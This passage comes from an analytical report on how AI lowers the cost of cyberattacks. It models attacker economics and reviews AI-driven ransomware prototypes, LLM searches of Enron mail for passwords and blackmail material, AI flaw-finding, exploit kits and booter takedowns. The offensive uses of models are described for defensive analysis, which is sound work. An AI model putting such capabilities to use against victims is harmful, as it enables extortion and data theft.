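Attackers can improve their chances by choosing promising victims, but these are hard to identify. Herley treats this as a screening problem, like testing for a rare disease. For example, a scheme might earn £40,000 per success but work at only one office in 10,000. At £10,000 an attempt, one attempt in four must succeed for the attackers to break even. By Herley's method, they would need some outward sign, such as the firm's trade or postcode, that is more than 3,000 times as common among offices where the scheme would work as among the rest. At £50 an attempt, they need only one success in 800, and the sign need be only about 13 times as common. Mammograms, after decades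 of refinement, achieve a ratio of about 14.5 on the figures Herley gives. A test about as good as a mammogram would therefore make the scheme practical at £50 an attempt, but not at £10,000.

### Sixteen times the targets, 1.6 times the value

When attacks become cheaper, the number of new victims depends on how many small targets there are for each large one. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

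Suppose there are a million firms, and the amount an attacker could extract from each follows a Pareto distribution, a pattern in which a few very large values sit above a great many small ones. The smallest amount is £1,000. The tail index, which sets how quickly large values become rare, is 1.2. The share of firms worth more than some amount v is then

(£1,000 / v)^1.2

An attack is profitable when pV > c, or V > c/p, where p is the chance of success, V is the attacker's gain from a successful attack, and c is the cost of an attack. If p is 5% for every firm and an attack costs £10,000, only firms that would yield more than £200,000 are worth attacking. If the cost falls to £1,000, the threshold falls to £20,000, which brings in lower-value targets such as surveyors.

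Lowering the threshold to a tenth multiplies the number of firms above it by 10^1.2, or about 16, but multiplies their total value by only about 1.6. In a Pareto distribution with tail index a, the average firm above any threshold is worth a/(a − 1) times the threshold, which is six times here because a = 1.2. The average value therefore also falls to a tenth, so total value grows by a factor of 10^1.2 / 10 = 10^0.2.

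| Cost of one attack | Smallest firm worth attacking | Firms worth attacking | Total the attacker could extract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £10,000 | £200,000 | About 1,730 | £2.1 billion |
| £1,000 | £20,000 | About 27,500 | £3.3 billion |
| £50 | £1,000 | 1,000,000 | £6.0 billion |

The value grows slowly because the richest firms were already worth attacking before the cost fell. The firms that become worth attacking when the cost falls to £1,000 have an average value of about £47,000, much like the surveyors.

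The algebra holds only while the threshold is at or above the smallest firm's value. Once an attack costs less than £50, every firm is already a target, so further price falls add none. The tail index must also be greater than 1, or the average is infinite. The result is sensitive to this index. If it were 2, a tenfold fall in cost would bring in 100 times the targets and 10 times the value. If bigger firms are harder to break into, both multipliers are larger, because the threshold drops further for the same fall in cost.

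There must also be enough attackers to reach all the firms newly worth attacking, and V must not fall as they do. Herley gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. Mass attacks turn stolen passwords and hijacked computers into commodities, and their price falls as the supply grows. Ransoms should fall less, since each victim is buying back its own files, but a firm that has just paid one gang may have no money left to pay another.

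The multiplier that best describes the harm depends on what the victims lose. Suppose half of all attacks scramble a firm's files, whether or not the firm pays, and the interruption costs each of those firms £20,000. If criminals attack every worthwhile firm once, cutting the cost per attack from £10,000 to £1,000 raises total interruption losses, which are proportional to the number of victims, from £17 million to £275 million. Expected ransoms rise only from £104 million to £165 million because they depend on the victims' wealth.

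Victims can lose far more than attackers gain because the attacker doesn't pay for the damage. A gang will cause £20,000 of disruption for a one-in-twenty chance of a ransom if the attempt is cheap enough. In an extreme case, the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in economic losses and brought in about $250,000, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025). That is about $16,000 lost for every dollar paid. WannaCry's purpose is still unclear, so it may not have been a serious attempt at profit. Still, judging the danger of cheap attacks by what criminals earn from them would miss most of the harm.

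### Tailoring the attack to each victim

Carlini and colleagues argued in May 2025 that language models would soon let criminals study each victim while still attacking many, much as Brundage and colleagues had forecast in 2018. Ordinary ransomware encrypts every file because nearly everyone wants their files back. But it seldom finds what a particular victim would pay most to protect, and someone with good backups can ignore it. A program that could read the surveyors' email might find a dispute they would pay far more to keep quiet. In the profit condition, tailoring raises V, and perhaps p, while automation keeps c low.

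In a test on half a million emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, a conventional search tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its hits were false. A language model found more than 600, and under 5% of its hits were false. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. On this dataset, the model was better value if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

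Searching for secrets cost much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given the mail of each of 150 employees and asked to describe everyone the employee wrote to. With no further help, it worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Doing this for the whole collection would cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars a person, and most people's mail will not contain anything so useful to a blackmailer. Searching images was even worse value. A search of a million random web images, at about a cent each, found 12 that contained real financial information, or about $800 for each one found.

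In another experiment, on the fixed cost of finding flaws in unpopular software, Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54, and 19 of the reports were correct, including three of high severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity flaw, not counting the time the researchers spent checking. By comparison, companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for flaws of the same general type. An exploit for a few hundred users is worth much less, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that such attacks were probably not yet profitable.

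The results were better for the attacker once the break-in had happened. For $3, a model navigated a large bank's website and filled in the forms to send $500 to another account, though the theft would have failed because the real bank would have asked the customer to confirm the transfer a second way. Given control of five web servers built with different software, a model added code to steal passwords on all five and restarted four. Any competent programmer could do the same on one server, but writing a single program that would work on thousands of different servers had been difficult.

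These experiments show that tailoring was technically possible in 2025 but often too expensive. Reading the Enron messages cost between $0.0001 and $0.0002 each, six to ten times Herley's ceiling for tailoring a spam email, and an attacker would still have to write something. At those prices, using a model to tailor bulk spam was not worthwhile. Models made the most difference where each victim might yield hundreds or thousands of dollars. Carlini and colleagues expected prices to keep falling and thought the remaining obstacle was cost, not ability. They also wrote that models were not yet good at finding zero-days in popular software. That is no longer true, but their argument about small targets did not depend on it.

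### What a 70-cent attack leaves out

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of automated ransomware, built at New York University, that contains written instructions instead of ready-made malicious code. Once running on a victim's computer, it uses a language model to write the code it needs. It surveys the machine, picks out sensitive files, chooses what to do with them and writes a ransom note that mentions the victim's documents. A complete run used 23,000 tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) and cost about $0.70 at GPT-5 prices. Raz and colleagues argue that gangs that had favoured large organisations could now profit from victims previously too small to be worth attacking.

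The 70 cents covers only part of an attack. The prototype starts on a computer that the attacker has already broken into. It does not spread to other machines or gain extra privileges, and Raz and colleagues did not model the negotiation or the payment. Making one step much cheaper has little effect if the other steps account for most of the cost. Suppose a gang spends £1,000 on each office, £900 of it on these missing steps. Automating the rest for 70 cents cuts the total to just over £900. In the Pareto illustration, that increases the number of firms worth attacking by about 13%, rather than sixteenfold. GPT-6.2 Astra's estimated $50 run through the Zero Energy test network is a better guide to the cost of the missing network stages, though it did not include collecting a ransom.

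The prototype also showed how cheap tools can hurt victims without enriching anyone. The smaller of the two models that Raz and colleagues tested wrote working encryption code in eight cases, but followed the specified method correctly in only one. An attacker could work around most of the errors, but in rare cases such a mistake makes files unrecoverable, even if the victim pays.

### Organisations that relied on being ignored

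Many organisations have, knowingly or not, based their security budgets on the profit condition. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for these firms, which have old software, few security staff and slow patching. A British government survey they cite found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. They think this neglect has often been close to rational. There were far fewer trained attackers than vulnerable firms, so most firms were not attacked, and a year without an attack gave managers no reason to spend more.

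Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this in three ways. Attackers can let a model control an intrusion without supervision, which lowers c directly. People without a technical education can take part, which increases the number of attackers. And investigators will find it harder to trace attacks, because AI-written code lacks the habits and reused tools that help identify its makers. If the risk of arrest deters a criminal as much as a £500 fee would, removing that risk has the same effect as making the attack £500 cheaper. The prediction about tracing is the least certain, since Murphy and Stone also expect defenders to develop new ways of tracing attacks eventually.

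Many weak firms may also have gone unharmed because attackers deliberately hold back, fearing that too much damage would force governments to respond. If so, cheaper attacks would change less than the profit condition suggests. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is harder to coordinate among many attackers than among few, and that attackers misjudge the damage anyway. For example, the group accused of attacking Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021 said it had never meant to cause fuel shortages. Their reply is persuasive for newcomers, who have no working relationship with any government to protect, but weaker for the established gangs that governments already pressure.

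Irregular's *Offense at Scale* (2026) calls the general assumption "attacker scarcity". Its example is a software company with 50 employees, which faces little risk of an expert intrusion because experts have better targets, not because it is well defended. Irregular argues that a model can undermine this assumption without carrying out whole attacks, as long as it speeds up the steps where attackers used to wait for a specialist. The argument is consistent with the economics, but Irregular sells evaluations of AI models and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its evidence is that models can now solve expert-level tasks, such as forging a digital signature by breaking an unusual signing scheme. The paper gives no figures for the cost of an attack or the number of small firms that have suffered one.

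*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues, from the attacker's side, that an AI agent does not have to be an expert hacker, because a gang that can try thousands of targets for almost nothing needs only a few successes. In the surveyors' case, at £50 an attempt and £40,000 a ransom, the gang could fail 799 times in 800 and still break even. The argument is sound if "almost nothing" includes the cost of finding victims and collecting the money, but limits outside the attack itself may keep that cost up. Criminals also have to adopt the tools. Collier, Hughes and Thomas studied AI-assisted coding among cybercriminals and found that it had made little difference to the business so far, according to net.wars' *The Sutton effect*.

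### Attackers who do not want money

The profit condition does little to explain attacks made for other reasons. Carlini and colleagues mention the Morris worm, an early program that spread across the internet, which they attribute to curiosity, and the hackers who changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice" in 1996. Other attackers want to disrupt a service, steal trade secrets or disable an enemy's infrastructure. Herley points out that many of these attackers succeed as soon as they get in, whereas a thief still has to turn access into cash.

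A hobbyist with £500 to spend and no expectation of earning it back can make one attack at £500 or ten at £50. The price limits how many targets the hobbyist attacks, but not which ones. A hospital that can't afford a ransom is a poor target for a gang but may be an excellent one for a saboteur. When Raz and colleagues ran their prototype on an industrial controller, the models selected file destruction over ransom, which would suit an attacker who wanted to stop the machinery.

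States differ again, because many can already afford the attacks they most want to make. Carlini and colleagues left them out for this reason, judging that 2025 models would add little to what a government's own specialists could do. A state that has spent a year failing to get into one ministry gains nothing from a lower price per attempt if every attempt still fails. It needs a higher probability of success, p, against a hardened target, and the novelty criterion is better suited to detecting that. Cheaper attacks would still let the same state pursue lower-priority targets, such as the ministry's suppliers and perhaps eventually the surveyors who hold the drawings of its building.

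## What limits the harm that cheaper attacks do?

A ransomware gang that breaks into five hundred offices a month still needs people to collect the ransoms. Someone has to answer the victims' messages, persuade them that paying will restore their files, and move the money out of reach of the police. If the gang has only enough people to handle twenty victims a month, cheaper break-ins won't bring in many more ransoms. There are other reasons to expect less harm than the fall in price suggests. Attackers are slow to take up new exploits, they already have cheap ways in, and AI also helps defenders.

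### The work after the break-in

*Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) describes the people who keep criminal services running. It draws on eleven interviews with people who ran booters, websites that knock a target offline for a fee, and on searches of an archive of 25 criminal forums and chat channels. The interviewees spent most of their time on maintenance, such as renting servers, moving when a hosting company threw them out, and helping customers whose payments had failed. Few competent people were willing to manage the servers, and a booter could quickly lose its reputation when one of them left. One provider, who had to scan for usable machines every few hours, lost all motivation after almost a year and quit.

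Getting paid took work too. One group avoided Western Union because its users were easy to catch. It opened PayPal accounts under random email addresses and attached gift cards bought in supermarkets. PayPal restricted any account that received a lot of money, so the group wrote a script to spread payments across many accounts. With that scheme, doubling the income would require roughly twice as many accounts, even if attacks became cheaper.

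This evidence comes from a small, low-value part of cybercrime, before AI models could do office work. According to Collier and colleagues, criminals had automated so little of it because many groups lacked the technical skill, and because police and legitimate companies kept shutting their services down. AI agents can now supply much of the skill, but they can't stop PayPal from freezing an account, so shutdowns are likely to remain an obstacle for longer.

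The harm also depends on where in the attack the bottleneck falls. A shortage of negotiators limits what the gang earns, but the victims' files are scrambled before negotiations begin. If each attack costs £10,000, a gang that can handle only twenty victims has good reason to choose its targets carefully. At £50 an attack, it can hit five hundred offices for £25,000 and negotiate with the twenty that seem likeliest to pay, while the other 480 still lose their files.

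### Why attackers keep using old exploits

Much security advice assumes that someone will eventually exploit every serious flaw. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argued that mass attackers do nothing of the kind. Developing an exploit is expensive, while continuing to use an old one costs almost nothing. An attacker who dislikes unnecessary work will therefore wait until enough owners have patched the old flaw. In their model, the best time to wait before adopting a new exploit is

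T* = (1/δ) × log[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × G ]

C is the cost of developing the exploit and r is the revenue from each machine, so C/r is the number of machines needed to recover that cost. G is the number of machines that the new exploit would reach and the old ones would not. λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the attacker's discount rate, or how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The formula applies as long as the bracket is at least 1. The wait is longer when the exploit costs more to develop and shorter when it reaches many machines that the old ones would not.

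Allodi and colleagues tested the model on 2013 records from the security company Symantec, which covered attacks on more than a million computers. Attackers generally used only one exploit for each version of a program. A later attack became more likely to use a new vulnerability than the old one only after about 800 days. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

The main exception involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7. Attackers used both, although one would have been enough. The published exploit code for one was essentially the code for the other, rearranged and with different variable names, so the second exploit took almost no extra work. The model predicts this when C is close to zero, and an AI that writes exploits with little effort could make such cases normal. Allodi and colleagues also couldn't rule out that their data looked this way because very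 few people could write exploits, a limit that AI would also weaken.

Some criminals already use new vulnerabilities. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers exploit, reported that ransomware gangs used only a small number of new ones in 2025. But 56.4% of the year's ransomware vulnerabilities were discovered because someone was already exploiting them as zero-days.

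Attackers' reluctance to write new exploits limits the variety of exploits in use but has little effect on the number of victims. A gang that never writes another exploit can still use its old one against every unpatched gateway on the internet. The work-aversion model gives some reason to expect that most newly found flaws will go unused, but that would not protect the surveyors from an old exploit.

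### The cheapest way in

Attackers often don't need an exploit. Someone who wants to tamper with a widely used software package could look for a zero-day in the server that hosts it, or buy a developer's stolen password. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that attackers choose the cheapest reliable route, so cheaper research into new flaws doesn't automatically produce more attacks. They use "bugonomics" to mean the economics of finding, proving and fixing software flaws.

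Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches found that 20% began with an exploited vulnerability, 22% with abused credentials such as stolen passwords, and 16% with phishing. The security company Mandiant found a higher share for exploitation, 33% of the cases in which it could identify how the attacker got in. Many of those exploits used known vulnerabilities. Public accounts can make the attacker's method look cleverer than it was. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observed that almost every cybercrime gets reported as sophisticated, including very ordinary ones.

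Attackers can substitute one method for another, so the price that matters is that of the cheapest method that works. Suppose a working password for a company costs £500 and a zero-day that would get into the same company costs £1 million. If AI cuts the price of the zero-day to £100,000, the attacker still buys the password. If AI cuts the cost of stealing passwords to £50, every company with careless staff becomes cheaper to attack. Substitution is therefore a reason to worry less about cheap zero-days, at least for ordinary targets, but not about cheap phishing, which makes it hard to use as a defence of the novelty criterion.

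Against a hardened target, where a stolen password is useless without a code from a phone and staff report suspicious emails, a zero-day may be the cheapest route left. In that case, the attacker saves the full £900,000.

Pesoli and colleagues add that a flaw is a long way from a usable weapon. In 2024 one buyer was reportedly offering $5 million to $7 million for exclusive, working access to iPhone zero-days. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have a model exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. It got two crude exploits, which worked only in a test version without some of the browser's defences. Anthropic published that result in March 2026, when the gap between a flaw and a usable weapon was real. The gap had narrowed sharply by September, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

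### What each stage of an attack costs

The saving from AI also depends on which stages it makes cheaper. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in 2025, starting from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, involving attackers from over 20 countries. These included researching published flaws, adding encryption to malware and writing more persuasive fraudulent emails. They then chose seven types of attack to represent the wider threat:

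- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic
- interception of messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page for other visitors to run

To find which stages of an attack take the most work and money, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take, without AI, to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. The experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses for each stage. Rodriguez and colleagues called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total.

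| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

On these averages, a model that made weaponization free would leave 64% of the attack's cost, so the attack would be only about 1.6 times cheaper. Making reconnaissance free as well would make it 2.2 times cheaper. A tenfold saving, which Google DeepMind once used as a threshold, would require large cuts at nearly every stage.

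Gemini 2.0 Flash fell far short of that, solving 11 of the 50 test challenges. It did best at operational security, meaning avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible, with a success rate of 40%. It succeeded 30% of the time in malware development, 11% in gathering information and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that existing tests focused too little on reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access once inside), where they saw significant potential for AI. But they linked evasion and persistence mainly to installation and to command and control, which together made up less than a tenth of the experts' costs, so the model did best where there was little money to save.

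By late 2026 this limit was much weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra covered many stages of an attack in a single run through the Zero Energy test network, so the saving was no longer limited to one or two stages. The experts' figures also describe some of the most ambitious attacks on record. A gang attacking small offices, by contrast, pays for weaponization once and spreads the cost over every victim, and most of its negotiating and laundering falls outside the seven stages.

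### When defence gets cheaper too

Defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws and fix them first. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They used contest success functions, which give the chance that an attack succeeds at each level of effort by the two sides. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks that use undiscovered software flaws, extra investment favoured the attacker when both sides were investing little and the defender when both were investing a lot.

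A simple calculation, much cruder than their models, shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. Their searches are independent. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender has not fixed. If the defender fixes a share q of the flaws it finds, the attacker's chance is

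1 − (1 − p(1 − pq))^10

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Attacker gets in if the defender fixes every flaw it finds | Attacker gets in if the defender fixes half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 99.9% |

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that when every discovery leads to a fix, better tools help the attacker at first and then the defender. If the defender fixes only half of what is discovered, that shift to the defender never happens. The hopeful part of the argument therefore depends on fixes keeping up with discoveries.

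### Counting exploited flaws in 2026

In July 2026, forecasters expected about 66,000 new vulnerabilities for the year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reported that the count had passed 100,000 by 18 November. That was more than double the total for 2025. Press coverage that month, citing VulnCheck, reported that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

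If attackers exploit a constant share of flaws, the number they exploit doubles when the total doubles. At 1.4%, for example, they would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000.

The underlying figures suggest a smaller rise, because the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year. The 1.4% is that count divided by the number of flaws published in the same six months. A year earlier the ratio was 1.9%, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Many of the 495 were published in earlier years, so the ratio isn't the share of new flaws that attackers exploit. CyberScoop reported that this share was about 1% for 2025, or 422 of more than 40,000 flaws.

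Other organisations count differently. Cisco's threat intelligence unit based its figures on the list of exploited flaws kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google's threat researchers have also published a count (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

| Who counted | Flaws published | Flaws exploited |
| --- | --- | --- |
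| VulnCheck | Up 45% in the first half of 2026 on the previous half-year | Up 10% |
| Cisco Talos | Up 105% in a year, as of October 2026 | Up 37% |
| Google | Monthly total doubled between January and August 2026 | 141 in eight months, against 127 in all of 2025 |

All three found more exploited flaws, and VulnCheck and Talos found that the number of exploited flaws was growing more slowly than the number published. VulnCheck had counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, so 495 in half a year is a pace about 12% higher. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several lists, including VulnCheck's, showed 674 in the first eight months of 2026, a pace of roughly 1,000 a year and well short of 1,400. The numbers may still rise, because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication and much of the surge came late in the year.

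The falling ratio also overstates the improvement. More organisations can now issue identifiers for vulnerabilities, so part of the growth in published flaws comes from a change in record-keeping. Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other, largely for this reason. None of these lists measures harm, since a single exploited flaw may affect one company or a hundred thousand.

### The backlog of fixes

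Microsoft has shown how many vulnerabilities a rich company can fix. According to Talos, Microsoft averaged about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June 2026, then issued 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws, according to Hinton.

Progress on the flaws found by Anthropic's models has been much slower. Anthropic launched a public ledger in May and said that Claude had produced 23,019 findings. By VulnCheck's midyear report, 126 had become published vulnerabilities, and attackers had exploited one. In November, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported a later VulnCheck review that counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the reported flaws had a recorded fix. VulnCheck concluded at midyear that AI discovery had been overhyped, but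 it sells data on exploitation and has an interest in directing attention there. The low number of known attacks is encouraging, but attackers' models may also be able to find the flaws that remain unfixed.

Pesoli and colleagues explain the backlog by separating the costs that people lump together as "finding bugs":

total cost = generating reports + checking them + proving their impact + preparing fixes + reviewing and releasing them

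AI first made reports cheap to generate. In an early project on Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. If each report took an expert between half an hour and two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000. Many open-source projects have no such budget, so volunteers check reports in their evenings.

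Mozilla later showed that the backlog can be avoided. It built Anthropic's Mythos Preview model into its existing systems for testing, removing duplicates and releasing patches. Mozilla credited the model with finding 271 of the bugs addressed in Firefox 150, and it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Pesoli and colleagues want companies that depend on open-source software to pay for similar work, and to send maintainers tested fixes instead of raw reports.

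A patch protects only the people who install it, and its release can help attackers exploit the flaw against those who haven't. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch fixed than to search for zero-days. According to Greig, they attributed the 2026 rise in exploitation to the rapid use of high-risk exploits, not to a surge in new zero-days. Defenders who find and fix a flaw can therefore make attacks cheaper against owners who patch slowly.

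Attacks on OpenEMR, a free medical records system used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers, show how few flaws an attacker needs. More than 100 vulnerabilities in it became public in November 2026. VulnCheck set up deliberately vulnerable copies, and attackers started on five of the flaws within a day. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the copies recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days. The attackers used only six of the new flaws and two older ones, which were enough to steal database passwords and install backdoors.

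## What happened when earlier attack tools became cheap and widely available?

Attacks became cheaper several times before AI was involved. Since the early 2000s, people who could not write an exploit have been able to download one, rent one by the month, or pay a website to carry out the whole attack. Researchers call this commoditization, meaning that a skilled technique becomes a product or service. If cheaper attacks are a hazard in themselves, these episodes should have brought more attacks and larger losses.

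None of these cases was a controlled experiment. The tools spread while the internet was growing, and researchers often started counting attacks only once a tool was in use. Some of the best evidence comes from cases where police or a payment company took a cheap service away and researchers measured how the number of attacks changed.

### Exploits that anyone could download

In 2003 the security researcher H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free toolkit that keeps exploits in a common format. The user picks an exploit, enters the target's address and chooses what to run if the exploit works. Defenders use it to test their networks, but it helps intruders just as much. Once somebody had written a Metasploit exploit for the surveyors' gateway, a person who had never heard of a buffer overflow could use it.

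Metasploit's own effect on crime is hard to isolate, because exploits also circulate through public databases and mailing lists. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) measured how often and how soon exploit code becomes public, but did not count attacks. Of 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years, 3,164, or about 4%, had a public exploit. The median wait for those exploits was two days, though a few very late ones raised the mean to 91. Free exploit code therefore made a small minority of flaws easier to attack, usually within days.

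Anyone can read an open-source program's code, which should make it easier to work out how to exploit a flaw in it. Ransbotham's *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?* therefore counted and compared attempts to exploit flaws in open-source and closed-source software, using two years of data that included 400 million alerts from intrusion detection systems, according to HITBSecNews' *Open-Source Could Mean an Open Door for Hackers* (2010). The open-source flaws were more likely to be attacked. The attacks also started sooner, reached more targets and were more numerous, LinuxInsider reported.

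We would expect this if cheaper exploits lead to more attacks, but the two groups of software also differ in other ways. For example, open-source programs run many internet-facing servers, so attackers may encounter them more often. Alerts also record attempted attacks, most of which probably fail.

Later data show the same pattern. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* uses records from nearly 500 organisations to study vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Owners also took about 10 days longer to fix these flaws, although some people defend early release on the grounds that it makes owners patch faster. It isn't clear how much of the 98-day difference was caused by early release, since exploit code sometimes becomes public because attackers are already using it.

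### Renting a way into the browser

An exploit kit is a package of exploits for web browsers and their add-ons, such as Flash and Java, installed on a web server. Hacked legitimate websites redirect their visitors to that server. The kit checks which browser and add-ons each visitor has, sends a matching exploit, and installs whatever program the kit's customer supplies. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) described how exploit kits separated the job of breaking into computers from making money out of them.

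Exploit kits came to require less skill from customers, but they did not always get cheaper. A licence for one called Phoenix cost $400 in 2009 and at least $2,200 by 2012. Blackhole, the most popular kit, cost up to $500 a month to rent, and its author handled the hosting and kept the exploits up to date.

Customers could also buy visitors to infect. One service paid website owners between $0.80 and $3.00 for every thousand visitors they sent. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel suggested that it infected 9% to 14% of visitors. At those rates, the traffic cost between about half a cent and three cents per infected computer, before the rent and the service's own profit.

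Grier and colleagues examined 77,000 malicious web addresses. Nearly half of the domains where an infection began led to an exploit kit, and at least 32 families of malware were spreading through infected web pages. These figures show how widely the kits had spread by the spring of 2012, but not how many infections would have happened without them. Some evidence suggests that price mattered. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) studied a Russian criminal market where exploits sold for between $150 and $8,000, and found that high prices limited their large-scale use.

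Exploit kit attacks recorded by the security company Trend Micro then fell from 27 million in 2015 to 8.8 million in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically* (2017). The likely explanation is the arrest of 50 people in Russia whom investigators linked to Angler, the leading kit of the time. Angler accounted for more than 57% of recorded incidents in 2015 and nearly disappeared in the second half of 2016.

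But arrests cannot be the whole explanation. Blackhole had also vanished after arrests, at the end of 2013, and several kits, including Angler, competed to replace it (Sophos, 2016). In 2016 a kit called RIG took over from Angler but never came near the earlier volume. Another major kit, Nuclear, had already disappeared by the end of April (SecurityWeek, 2016), more than five weeks before Sophos recorded its last Angler attack.

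The supply of usable exploits had shrunk between the two sets of arrests. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 reported that by 2017 no major kit had included a new zero-day for more than a year, and that fewer people were using the browsers that kits could attack. A Proofpoint researcher told Dark Reading that software makers and owners were patching too quickly for kits to earn a reasonable return. The arrests probably removed the market leader both times, but in 2016 left too little to sell for a successor to grow. Recorded Future (2020) found that kit use was still reduced years later.

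Some criminals kept going as the kits declined. Proofpoint saw a large rise in malicious email over the same period, so the fall in kit attacks overstates any fall in crime.

### Knocking a rival offline for $10

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reports that the booters described earlier usually cost $10 to $20 for a month of attacks strong enough to disconnect a home or an unprotected website. Such attacks would probably disconnect the surveyors' gateway too. In the paper's statistical model, attacks grew by about 1% a week between mid-2016 and early 2019, or roughly two-thirds a year.

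Most of these attacks did little damage. Research cited by Collier and colleagues found that 89% of American victims and 98% of British ones were home users, and that more than half of the attacks lasted under five minutes. Many customers were teenagers who wanted to throw an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. Cheap, widely available tools had created a large new group of attackers, very few of whom were trying to make money from their victims.

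Police intervened often enough for researchers to estimate the effects. Collier and colleagues compared the number of attacks each week with the number expected from the existing trend and the time of year.

| Intervention | Estimated fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, a large booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
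| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

A trend can change for other reasons, so the most convincing result comes from comparing countries. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. Only users in the UK saw the adverts. Attacks on UK addresses stopped increasing, while attacks on American addresses increased faster than before.

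*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect faded soon after the adverts stopped. It also studied a much larger operation, in which police seized 49 domains in December 2022, taking half of all working booters offline, and 13 more in May 2023. The December seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most. They may not have caused all of that drop, because attacks also dipped in two of the four datasets at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. The May seizures had almost no measurable effect, and every booter they hit was back within days.

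Nearly half of the booters seized in December never reopened, and those that returned under new addresses drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Yet the number of attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that newer booters took over the business, or that customers switched to other methods, because demand remained.

### Mirai in other people's hands

In August 2016 a program called Mirai began taking over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. It scanned the internet for devices and tried to log in with a list of 62 common factory username and password pairs. An older program, BASHLITE, had done much the same with a shorter list, but Mirai scanned far faster. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) found that Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours.

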